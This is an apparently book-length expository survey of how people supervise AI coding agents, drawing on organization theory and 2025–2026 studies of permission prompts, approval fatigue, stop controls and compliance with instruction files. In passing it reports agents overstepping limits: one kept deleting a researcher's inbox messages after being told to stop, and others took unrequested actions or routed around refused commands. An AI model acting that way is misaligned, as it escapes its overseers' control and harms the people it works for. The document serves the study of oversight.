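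In 1996, Philip Podsakoff, Scott MacKenzie and William Bommer combined 435 relationships from 22 studies in a meta-analysis. On average, the substitutes accounted for more of the variation in employees' attitudes, role perceptions and performance than leaders' behavior did. This finding again concerns c and does not establish the theory, because separate correlations of rules and supervision with performance do not show whether supervision matters less where there are more rules.

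In *Neutralizing substitutes for leadership theory*, Dionne, Yammarino and colleagues (2002) had 940 subordinates in 49 organizations rate 156 leaders. They generally found no sign that substitutes for leadership, such as rules, weakened the leader's effect. They also did not find that leaders worked through the substitutes, for instance by training people who then needed less direction. They suspected that earlier positive results came from common-source bias, which arises when the same person rates the boss, the rules and the outcome.

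There are some reasons not to dismiss the theory yet. Interactions are hard to detect in surveys, particularly when everybody in the sample works under similar rules. *An exploration of substitutes for leadership* reports interactions in a sample deliberately spread across Mintzberg's types of organization. Many tests also cover more than supervision in the sense used here. For example, *Culture-Free Leadership Effectiveness Versus Moderators of Leadership Behavior* (1987) tested the effects of leaders' rewards and punishments on Taiwanese workers, and found that none of the proposed substitutes reversed those effects. A written procedure might make step-by-step instructions unnecessary without replacing praise for good work. Substitution also requires only that the leader's effect shrink, not that it reverse.

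These studies also measured how strongly supervision affects people, but not how many supervisors an organization needs. If rules let a supervisor oversee 20 clerks instead of 4, her attention might matter just as much to each clerk when they need it, so such surveys could miss the saving that the refund office made. They still suggest that an organization should keep its supervisors until it has checked what happens without them.

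### The gypsum plant

The sociologist Alvin Gouldner had already described in *Patterns of Industrial Bureaucracy* (1954) how rules could bring supervision back. He and his students studied a gypsum mine and the factory above it, where a new manager had replaced a popular, easygoing one. Under pressure from head office to raise production, the new manager enforced rules that his predecessor had let slide. He also replaced some of the supervisors and watched the work more closely, so at first rules and supervision increased together. Miners resisted the rules more successfully than surface workers did.

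Gouldner described several ways that rules helped the managers and supervisors who used them. A written rule spares a supervisor from repeating the same order and lets him present a demand as company policy instead of his own wish. Workers accept such a demand more easily from someone they regard as no better than themselves. Rules also provide what Gouldner called remote control. A manager can check time cards in his office to see who arrived late, without standing at the gate. Because a published rule gives fair warning, workers are less likely to see a punishment as personal. Supervisors can also use rules to bargain, by overlooking small violations in return for cooperation.

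However, workers also learn from a rule how little they can do without getting into trouble. If a rule requires them to be at their machines by eight, someone who arrives on time but works slowly has still complied. Rules can therefore lead resentful workers to do only the minimum. When output disappoints, managers supervise more closely, workers resent it and put in less effort, and managers turn to rules again to ease the tension. March and Simon restated the argument in 1958 as a loop in which each remedy helps bring back the problem it was meant to solve.

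A study of one plant cannot show how common this loop is, and the change of manager makes it hard to separate the effect of the rules from that of the man who enforced them. Later researchers distinguished rules that help people do their work from rules meant to force compliance, and the loop fits the second kind better. Still, researchers can check each link in the loop separately, and some links do not depend on how workers feel.

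| Link in the argument | Does it depend on resentment or withheld effort? |
|---|---|
| A supervisor repeats fewer orders because the rule is written down | No. Workers only have to know the rule and follow it |
| A manager can spot violations from a distance | No. The manager needs only a clear rule and a record of what happened |
| Workers feel less friction when a rule replaces a personal order | Yes |
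| Workers learn the minimum from the rule | No. This is just information |
| Workers do the minimum and stop | Usually. But a willing worker may also take the rule for a full description of the job |
| Managers respond to poor results with closer supervision | No. They may do so whatever the cause |
| Closer supervision makes workers put in less effort | Yes |

The refund clerk who put the recalled heater back on the shelf did not resent her supervisor, but somebody still has to check her work for problems the rule doesn't cover. An AI agent could create the same need for supervision, also without resentment, if it treated its instruction file as a complete description of the task.

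At the gypsum plant, closer supervision made resentful workers put in less effort, so it helped cause the problem it was supposed to fix. The refund clerk's supervisor, by contrast, catches what the rule missed. If she then adds recalled products to the rule, she may be able to check less the following week.

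## Direct supervision of an AI agent

A person supervises an AI agent in much the same way as a refund clerk. The person assigns the task, approves some steps before the agent takes them, watches progress, interrupts, corrects mistakes, and accepts or rejects the result. Each of these acts takes attention, and people cut back on some far more than on others. Most of the evidence comes from programmers, who took up agents early. Programmers can test what an agent produces, so supervision may be harder in other kinds of work.

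### Assigning the task

People usually assign a task by typing a prompt. For a larger job, they may ask the agent for a plan and revise it before work begins. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers split large jobs into pieces they could test separately, and some wrote the crucial lines of code themselves to show the agent what they wanted. They did this work early so that they would have less to review later. They found it hard to judge how much to spell out. One developer kept telling agents to use Python even where it seemed obvious, while others found that agents overlooked constraints that the plan left out.

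After that, people leave most of the detail to the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and uses a model to classify who made each decision. People made about 70 percent of the decisions on what to do, but only 20 percent of those on how to do it. A typical session had about four turns, each a prompt and the work that followed. On average, a prompt led to 10 actions and 2,400 words of output. Users who seemed expert in the task got about 12 actions from each prompt, and novices about five. The agent works more like Galbraith's aircraft designers, who get a weight limit and a delivery date, than like a football team whose quarterback calls every play.

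### Approving steps

Many harnesses can pause to ask the user for permission before the agent runs a command or changes a file. Some ask only about riskier steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences and requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most permission requests in current products show only the raw command. This may tell the user very little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a Python setup script. The request looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

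Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then ran a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permission requests. About 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent skimmed them, and 21 percent approved them by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time.

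Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), however, reports from usage logs that users approve 97 percent of permission requests. That could be sensible if nearly all the commands are harmless, so Anthropic also tested whether people refuse dangerous ones. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study, did not tell them what it was measuring, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. They caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

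The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Anthropic also had a product to promote, an automatic mode in which a classifier checks each action and blocks risky ones. The classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Low stakes could explain why testers caught so few dangerous commands overall, but they less easily explain why the testers' catch rate fell by more than two-thirds as requests accumulated.

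People may stop reading an agent's requests because so few are dangerous. If a request takes 15 seconds to read properly and one in 1,000 is dangerous, a careful user would spend more than four hours reading to find one dangerous command. Each harmless request also makes the next seem less worth reading, so asking more often can make supervision worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request, and finds that a system is safest when it refers only some actions to the reviewer.

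Many users turn permission requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyzes 290 user reports about agents and files, 80 of which involved automatic approval. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. In August, Anthropic made its automatic mode the default for individual and team subscribers. The user now makes decisions mainly when Claude asks for one, or when the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in one session. This puts the user in the position of Galbraith's manager, who deals only with exceptions.

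Fatigue is only part of the problem, because people also approve actions that look helpful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task, such as posting publicly that the user was traveling. Yan compared three arrangements.

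| Arrangement | Requests per person | Time spent, including setup | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user decides on every action | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 60% |
| A model allows some actions and refers the rest | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 54% |
| The user sets four rules in advance | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 40% |

People who checked every action let through 40 percent of those that went beyond the task, even though they had only 18 decisions to make. Of the 34 people in that group, 30 allowed a call to the airport that nobody had requested.

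Users in the third group could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them, and they then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Yan had recruited extra people for this group after random assignment ended, which makes the comparison between groups less reliable. But the rules clearly did little to replace supervision, since users mostly chose not to decide in advance.

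Approval seems to work better for plans. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans they see, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. A plan may just contain more to disagree with. It also arrives before the work starts and describes the work in terms the user cares about. But the agent may later depart from the plan, and several of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done.

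### Watching and interrupting

While an agent works, the user can read a log of its actions and whatever reasoning it displays. The developers at Microsoft and elsewhere rarely did so. They usually noticed trouble indirectly, for instance when a run took unusually long. Most had assigned small tasks, so they could wait for the result. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42 percent said they sometimes skipped the agent's reasoning or stopped reading it early because of time, fatigue or too much information.

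Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code worked for a median of about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. One turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes in October 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, although this figure then fell somewhat. These numbers are probably out of date, since by August Anthropic was describing a customer whose research agents ran overnight. Other kinds of agent may run for less time between checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems by Pan and colleagues, who found that 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

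People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. In Anthropic's data, new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each step and instead intervene when something goes wrong. It concedes that they may also take on harder tasks, which would need more correction however they supervised.

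In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69 percent of respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents. This is compatible with the previous result, though it seems to describe much closer supervision. Someone who interrupts 9 percent of turns at random will interrupt at least once in about 31 percent of four-turn sessions, so people can truthfully say they interrupt agents even if they don't interrupt most sessions.

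In almost a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17 percent, they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude also stopped on its own to ask questions, most often to offer a choice between approaches. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted. Like the refund clerks' referrals, these questions do not show how many exceptions the agent misses.

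One person can supervise several agents at once if the agents ask for help when they need it. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* keeps three or four sessions going and checks on them when necessary. He goes back to reviewing each step when the work affects other teams.

### Correcting the work and accepting it

A user can correct an agent during a task by sending it a message. Some developers in the Microsoft study found this unreliable and preferred to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again. The user also has more to review after each correction, because the agent may have changed other parts of the code while fixing the fault.

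A person can also correct an agent by refusing permission, but the refusal is ambiguous because it may apply only to that command or to the whole approach. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests during a debugging session. The agent stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether this respected the refusal.

When the agent finishes, somebody has to decide whether to accept the work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Some faults passed the automatic checks supplied with the task, and the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants missed 43 of 71 such faults. In 34 of the missed cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

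Time and programming skill seemed to help participants catch the hidden fault. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Advanced programmers caught it 57 percent of the time and beginners 17 percent, though these groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had failed its checks, and only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are too small to be strong evidence.

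Two agents with similar accuracy can also need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's. An organization that chose between them on accuracy alone could have to review about a third more work.

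### The power to stop

Although people often approve and review badly, they can still do things that no standard can. A user can change the goal halfway through a task, which accounted for 5 percent of the interruptions in Anthropic's data. A standard written beforehand could not have included a goal that the user did not yet have. A person can also judge a case that nobody foresaw. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it changed others as well. The agent had stayed within its permissions, but the interviewee knew that it had not done what they meant.

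Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argues in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026) that companies should treat AI models like powerful insiders, who may make mistakes or be compromised even if they mean no harm. He therefore wants an authorized person to always be able to "pause or shut down a model mid-task". He also argues that the controls must sit outside the model.

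Yan recounts an incident that shows why the location of a stop control matters. A safety researcher had told an agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to. A typed order to stop only adds text to the agent's context window, whereas a stop control in the harness can end the run whatever the model does next. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that stopping an agent also withdraw any open permission requests, so that a late click on "approve" has no effect.

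A company has to build the stop control in advance, but somebody still has to decide when to use it. Software can stop an agent automatically, but only under conditions that someone has specified. A human supervisor can react to something nobody expected, provided she notices in time. Because she may well notice late, *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends designing agents to favor actions that people can reverse, such as writing a draft or moving a file to the recycle bin.

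### How agents differ from staff

An agent does not resent being watched, so the part of Gouldner's loop that depended on workers' resentment is missing. The difficulty is instead for the supervisor, who has to keep up with an agent that works very fast. A person reading 240 words a minute needs ten minutes to read the 2,400 words that an average prompt to Claude Code produces, while the median turn took about 45 seconds. The word count is an average and the turn length is a median, and they come from different studies, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

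Agents also differ from staff in what they remember. A clerk will probably remember a supervisor's correction the next day. An agent has the correction in its context window for the current session, if the session doesn't grow too long, but starts the next session without it unless a person or the harness has saved it. Developers in the Microsoft study therefore kept revising their instruction files, which turned their corrections into standards. One developer added to a list of things the agent must never delete.

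Approvals can become standards too, often with less thought. Claude Code users can click "don't ask again" on a request or write a rule that allows certain commands without asking. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written such a rule, and nearly all of them had one broad enough to permit almost any command. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only mean that someone was tired or in a hurry. In a few seconds, a user tired of reading requests can write a rule that also approves commands she would have refused.

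## Written procedures and instruction files

Organizations have long used standard operating procedures, which list the steps of a recurring job. Developers do the same when they write their corrections into an instruction file. A procedure saves a supervisor from repeating herself, and it also lets people rely on the work of colleagues they never speak to.

Suppose the refund office's procedure ends with a step for the returned goods. Clerks put items fit for resale in a blue bin and damaged ones in a red bin. The warehouse worker who empties the bins at night has never met the clerks, but she knows what each bin contains. Any two colors would work as long as everyone used them the same way. If one clerk sorts items by size instead, he still gives every customer the right refund, so anyone who checks only the refunds will find nothing wrong, but the warehouse worker has to open every box.

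Most trials of instruction files measure whether an agent completes its task, but many local rules exist to make one person's work fit with everyone else's.

### How instructions reach the agent

Developers usually keep the instruction file in the project's main folder. When a session starts, the harness copies the file's text into the prompt, where it stays for the whole run, as *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) describes.

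According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code can load an organization-wide policy, a project file and a developer's private preferences at the same time. It joins these texts, and none automatically overrides the others. If the company policy requires British spelling and the developer's file specifies American, the model receives both instructions.

The loading rules can also disable shared instructions without warning. By default, Claude Code reads a project's AGENTS.md only if it finds no CLAUDE files. If a developer adds a private CLAUDE.local.md to a project that relies on AGENTS.md, her agent stops receiving the shared instructions, while her colleagues' agents still receive them.

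Large projects often have additional instruction files in their subfolders. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, shows that some harnesses, including Mistral Vibe and OpenCode, load such a file only when the agent opens something in that folder. This approach keeps database rules, for example, out of the context window while the agent works on the website.

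A skill is a set of instructions for one kind of job, such as publishing a new version of a program. The harness shows the agent a short description of when to use the skill, and the agent opens the full text if the description seems to fit the job. Office staff use procedure binders in much the same way, reading the spines and taking down the one they need.

However the instructions arrive, the model weighs them against everything else in its context window, and it may not follow them.

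Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, tested how models weigh instructions from different sources. In 916 runs with nine models, they put contradictory rules in two places and recorded which rule the agent followed. On average, project files carried as much weight as the user's request and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). When a rule in a tool or skill description conflicted with a rule elsewhere, the agent usually followed the other rule. The trial used only four pairs of conflicting rules, and three of the nine models departed from the overall order, so a company cannot count on an agent to follow its project file when instructions conflict.

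### What developers write

Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, collected 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 open-source projects. Typical files for Claude Code and GitHub Copilot had around 500 words, and those for OpenAI's Codex about 335. One project had 21 lines on running commands, code style and folders, while another had 329 lines in 74 sections.

A hand classification of 332 of the files found that about 76 percent covered testing, 71 percent gave details such as code style, and 65 percent set out a development process, such as how to use version control. These are mostly procedures. Many files also contained descriptions rather than instructions, with 68 percent covering the program's architecture and 59 percent giving a general overview. Only about 15 percent mentioned security, and about the same share mentioned performance.

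*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a study of 466 projects that found no settled structure for instruction files and five different ways of phrasing instructions, including prohibitions. The paper also reports that developers considered architectural constraints very important, but their rule files mostly contained low-level instructions about workflow and formatting.

Developers revise the files often, mostly by adding to them. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that a typical edit to a Claude Code file added 57 words, while typical deletions were under 15 words for every product. In a sample of 100 later edits, 66 added instructions, 32 reworded existing ones and at most 19 removed any. One likely reason is that each agent failure can suggest a new rule. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) describes a developer who recorded 118 failures, nearly all within about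 six weeks.

### Effects on task success and cost

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether instruction files help agents. They took real changes from software projects, restored the code to its state before each change, and asked an agent to make the change again. The agent succeeded if its version passed every test. They used four combinations of agent and model, and ran each task once under each condition.

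The first 300 tasks came from SWE-bench Lite, a standard set drawn from popular Python projects. None of these projects had an instruction file written by its developers, so each agent generated one using its product's recommended command. The other 138 tasks came from 12 less familiar projects whose developers had written instruction files, so the researchers could compare developer-written files, agent-written files and no file.

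| Success on the 138 tasks | No file | Machine-written file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex with GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex with GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

Machine-written files lowered success by an average of 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite and 2 points on the other tasks. Neither change was statistically significant (p = 0.87 and p = 0.37). But they raised the cost of running the agents by 20 and 23 percent, respectively.

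Developers' files raised success by 2.4 points on average. A difference at least that large would occur about one time in five if the files had no effect (p = 0.21). Most of the gain came from Qwen, the weakest model, and the other three gained half a point on average. Developers' files did significantly better than machine-written ones (p = 0.038), though they also raised costs by up to 19 percent.

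The agents did act on the files. They ran uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. The projects that mention uv are the ones that use it, which may explain part of this gap. But agents also used more project-specific tools when the researchers added a file to the same task. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which helps explain the higher cost. When Gloaguen and colleagues cut the testing instructions from machine-written files, GPT-5.2's cost on the 138 tasks fell from 47 to 37 cents per task, with no significant change in success.

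The overviews did not noticeably reduce the number of steps agents took to reach the code they needed to change, and GPT-5.1 mini took more steps with a file than without one. Machine-written files probably repeated what the agent could learn elsewhere in the project. When the researchers deleted all the other documentation, these files raised success by 2.7 points on average and outperformed the developers' files.

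Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported a more favorable result in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*. They ran Codex on 124 small changes from ten projects, with and without the developers' AGENTS.md. With the file, the median run time fell by 29 percent, from 99 to 70 seconds, and the median amount of text the model produced fell by 17 percent. They inspected 50 of the tasks to make sure the agent had made a real attempt, but they did not test whether the code was correct, so some of the faster runs may have produced incorrect code.

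In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) tried to settle the disagreement with 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex on up to 17 tasks. The agents worked with no file, with the full AGENTS.md in every prompt, or with a set of reference pages they could open when needed.

| Share of runs that passed | No file | Full file | Pages on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
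| Codex | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

None of these differences is distinguishable from chance, but the trial was small. Khatri calculates that it had only a 57 percent chance of detecting a true effect of 30 points, and that detecting a 10-point effect reliably would take at least 120 tasks. The near misses are more informative. In one task, the agent had to renew a login token before it expired, but instead it wrote code that tried again after a failure. The agent had chosen the wrong design, and a general instruction file can't do much about this kind of mistake because no fact about the project would have corrected it.

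Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026), in *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, tested instruction files on a much larger task, in which an agent had to recreate a small Python library from the file alone. A model first examined the library and wrote the file, using one of 31 combinations of five categories, such as descriptions of functions or steps for rebuilding the library. The recreated library passed all the original tests in 13 percent of cases with GPT-5.4 and in none with Gemma 4, a smaller open model.

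Including more categories did not reliably help. For GPT-5.4, files that included rebuilding steps did best, with 13 complete passes out of 80, compared with 10 for files with examples of tests. With only one attempt at each library, a difference of three could easily be luck.

### Why the results differ

Khatri suggests that the earlier trials disagreed because different agents find different tasks difficult. A file can change the result only on tasks that the agent might either pass or fail, and those tasks differed between Claude Code and Codex. This may explain part of the disagreement, but the choice of agent doesn't explain why one trial found savings and the other found extra costs. The trial by Gloaguen and colleagues also included Codex with GPT-5.2, which is closely related to the model that Lulla and colleagues used. With the developers' files, its average cost on the 138 tasks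 rose from 38 to 54 cents, although the margins of error were wide.

The tasks and measures differed too. Lulla and colleagues chose changes of at most 100 lines in at most five files, and measured time and output. Much of an agent's bill can come from the text it reads, so an agent can finish sooner and write less without being any cheaper to run. In their trial, the median total of text read and written hardly changed.

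They also selected instruction files that described the project, its architecture, and its conventions, while the machine-written files in the other trial often duplicated existing documentation. The trial by Polandra and colleagues had no other documentation, so the file served as a specification of the whole product.

It is still unclear whether instruction files improve task success. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a comparison of four coding agents, mentions another evaluation in which rule files did improve it. On current evidence, though, a general instruction file is unlikely to make a capable agent much better at solving problems if the company already documents its code.

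### Conformity to local conventions

A file that leaves task success unchanged can still change how an agent works. In Khatri's trial, one project's AGENTS.md included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set an average of 2.4 times per attempt with the file in its prompt and 3.7 times without it. The comparison covers only four tasks and the difference could be chance, but one would expect a warning about slow tests to make the agent run them less often.

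*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) provides the cleanest test of conformity. Its instruction file required Claude Code to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked", supposedly for an internal audit system. The comment doesn't affect whether the program runs, and no model would add it by default. None of 524 functions had the comment without the file, while 67.7 percent of functions had it with a 250-line file.

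Across 1,650 sessions, McMillan detected no difference in compliance between files of 25 and 500 lines, between rules at the top and at the bottom, or when a second file contained a contradictory rule. The task mattered much more. Claude complied in 84 percent of functions when it built a button and 45 percent when it reorganized an existing sidebar. Claude Opus 4.7, the newest model in the trial, complied in 82 percent of functions in the runs where it produced code, but it also ran on a newer version of Claude Code, which may account for some of the improvement.

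Compliance also fell during a session. On average, each additional function lowered the odds of compliance by 5.6 percent, though the decline was uneven and McMillan looked for it only after seeing the data. When the task was to build an analytics page, Claude marked 98 percent of the page's component functions that were among the first three it wrote, but 14 percent of those that came sixteenth or later.

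Conformity is the result that matters for coordination. If the audit system finds functions by their comments and only 68 percent of functions comply with the rule, its list omits nearly a third of them. Somebody then has to search all the code for the rest, which is the work the rule was supposed to save. Similarly, if only two-thirds of the clay lumps in Mintzberg's pottery weighed four pounds, the thrower would have to weigh every one. An ordinary test of task success would not detect the noncompliance.

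A high rate of compliance can also be misleading, because the agent might have done the same thing without the rule. A company most needs to write down the rules that go against what models do by default, since agents already do the rest. Huang and colleagues measured compliance with these rules separately in their main trial, in which 12 models worked on 60 coding tasks with 25 to 35 rules each. Models followed 72 to 86 percent of all the rules that applied. Every model did worse on the rules that went against default behavior, following 66 to 79 percent of them.

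The exact percentages depend on the judge, another language model that made most of the decisions about compliance. In an earlier check, it agreed with human reviewers only 69 percent of the time. But when Huang and colleagues counted only the rules that a program could check, the average gap between the two kinds of rule was 13 points instead of 6.

### Why long rulebooks fail

An agent that follows each rule at a high rate can still often fail to follow the whole rulebook. If it follows each of n rules with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it follows all of them in a run is pⁿ. With 50 rules and a rate of 98 percent, the agent follows every rule in only about 36 percent of runs and breaks an average of one rule per run.

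| Number of rules | All followed, at 98% each | At 99% each | At 99.9% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 36% | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 13% | 37% | 90% |

Real rules are not independent. If an agent ignored the whole file in 2 percent of runs and obeyed it perfectly in the rest, it would follow each rule in 98 percent of runs, and it would follow all 50 together just as often. Conflicts between rules instead make the agent less likely to follow all of them than it would be if the rules were independent. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) gives the example of limits on the number of words, the number of sentences and the words per sentence, which are each easy to meet but harder to combine. It finds that such conflicts increase as instructions accumulate.

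The simple formula also wrongly assumes that p stays the same as the list grows. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write short essays while following 10 to 160 rules. Five rules covered things such as length and the exact closing sentence, and the rest required or banned particular words. A program checked every essay.

| Essays that followed every rule | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
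|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

If Sonnet 5 had followed each rule as reliably with 40 rules as with 10, it would have produced a perfect essay about 77 percent of the time (0.938⁴), but the actual rate was 24 percent. The added rules were simpler than the five fixed ones, so their difficulty can't explain the drop. Success rates ended at or near zero whether the rules were formatted as bullet points, plain text, prose or tables. Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message helped some models and hurt others.

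McMillan's finding that file length made no difference is compatible with this. McMillan measured one rule at a time, and a longer file can have little effect on whether the agent follows any single rule while greatly reducing the chance that it follows all of them. Much of the text in a real file is also description, which adds length without adding rules the agent could break.

Tests with more realistic instructions show the same problem. In the coding trial by Huang and colleagues, an average run had about 17 applicable rules that the judge could clearly mark as followed or broken. The best model followed 86 percent of such rules. If the chance of following each rule were independent of the others, the model would follow all 17 in about 8 percent of runs.

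*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews several earlier tests. AgentIF used long instructions from real agent applications, including conditional steps and rules for using tools, and the best model completely followed fewer than 30 percent of the instructions. The top score on AdvancedIF, which has up to 20 criteria per conversation, was 78 percent. Both tests date from 2025, so the best current models may do better.

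Part of the variation comes from how researchers check the answers. According to Kutomanov, *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) compared a judging model with a program on answers to ten simultaneous instructions. The judging model classified 66 percent of answers as following every instruction, compared with 21 percent for the program. A company that uses one model to check whether another followed its procedures could therefore greatly overestimate compliance.

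Some rules matter more than others. If 49 of the 50 rules concern code style and one forbids deleting customer records, the company should worry about compliance with that one rule, not the chance of a perfect run. It needs a far higher compliance rate on that rule, and would do better to have software block the deletion. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites a test in which agents complied with 67 percent of rules that appeared only in the prompt, compared with 88 percent when software outside the model also checked them.

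### Giving the agent fewer rules at a time

One remedy is to shorten the file, since a model follows ten rules more reliably than eighty. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) lists bloat and conflicting instructions among the common faults found in real files. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend that developers include only instructions the agent needs and cannot find elsewhere, such as unusual local conventions.

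A harness can also repeat the rules as the work goes on. Kutomanov describes an experiment in which models had to follow up to six requirements at once during a 20-turn conversation. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by an average of 22 points, so the models had partly lost track of rules they were able to follow. Repetition might also help with the decline McMillan saw within a session, although McMillan did not test it.

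Skills and files in subfolders reduce the number of rules in the prompt without deleting any, but an agent still has to follow a skill after opening it. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues, 2026) scored models on how closely they followed skill instructions during coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88 out of 100, and several cheaper models scored between 57 and 60. The researchers work for Tessl, a company that sells tools for coding agents.

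The agent also has to open the right text. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* reports that in a study of open-source projects with rules for AI contributions, agents that got no reminder opened the separate policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. In Khatri's trial, by contrast, the prompt included a hint to consult the reference pages, and on the project with the slow tests, Claude Code ran the full test set even less often than it did with the whole AGENTS.md in its prompt. A company can move most of its procedures out of the main instruction file, but it should leave a line there pointing to them.

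## Procedures built into software

Instead of writing a procedure in an instruction file, which an agent can disregard, a company can build it into the equipment. The bakery worker whom Mintzberg watched filling pie crusts on a turntable followed such a procedure. In *Structure in Fives*, Mintzberg credits the coordination of the worker's task to "whoever designed that turntable". A parent assembling a toy can misread the instructions or skip a step, but the pie filler had no instructions to read and could not change the order. The turntable would also have delivered cracked crusts the same way it delivered sound ones.

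### Personal, technical and bureaucratic control

The economist Richard Edwards made a similar distinction in *Contested Terrain* (1979), a history of how US employers controlled their workers. Heckscher (1980), in *Book Review — Contested Terrain*, summarizes Edwards's three types of control, which roughly followed one another. Under simple or personal control, managers give orders on their own authority. This broke down in the very large firms of the early twentieth century, where workers resisted arbitrary commands. Technical control builds the orders into machinery, as on an assembly line. Bureaucratic control spread after the Second World War and relies on written job descriptions, formal procedures for discipline and reward, and finely graded ranks. It also gives workers a reason to accept the rules by offering them a secure career.

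In Edwards's terms, a user who corrects an agent mid-task is using personal control, and software that blocks a command is a form of technical control. An instruction file resembles bureaucratic control, except that it offers the agent no career. According to Edwards, employers moved beyond technical control partly because workers resisted monotonous, machine-paced work. Agents don't resist such work, so a company that uses them doesn't have this reason to prefer written rules to built-in ones.

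Employers can also combine types of control. In *Edwards revisited*, Callaghan and Thompson studied a British call center through interviews and observation and found that technical and bureaucratic control worked together there. Companies can do the same with agents by stating a rule in the instruction file and enforcing it in software.

### Five kinds of built-in rule

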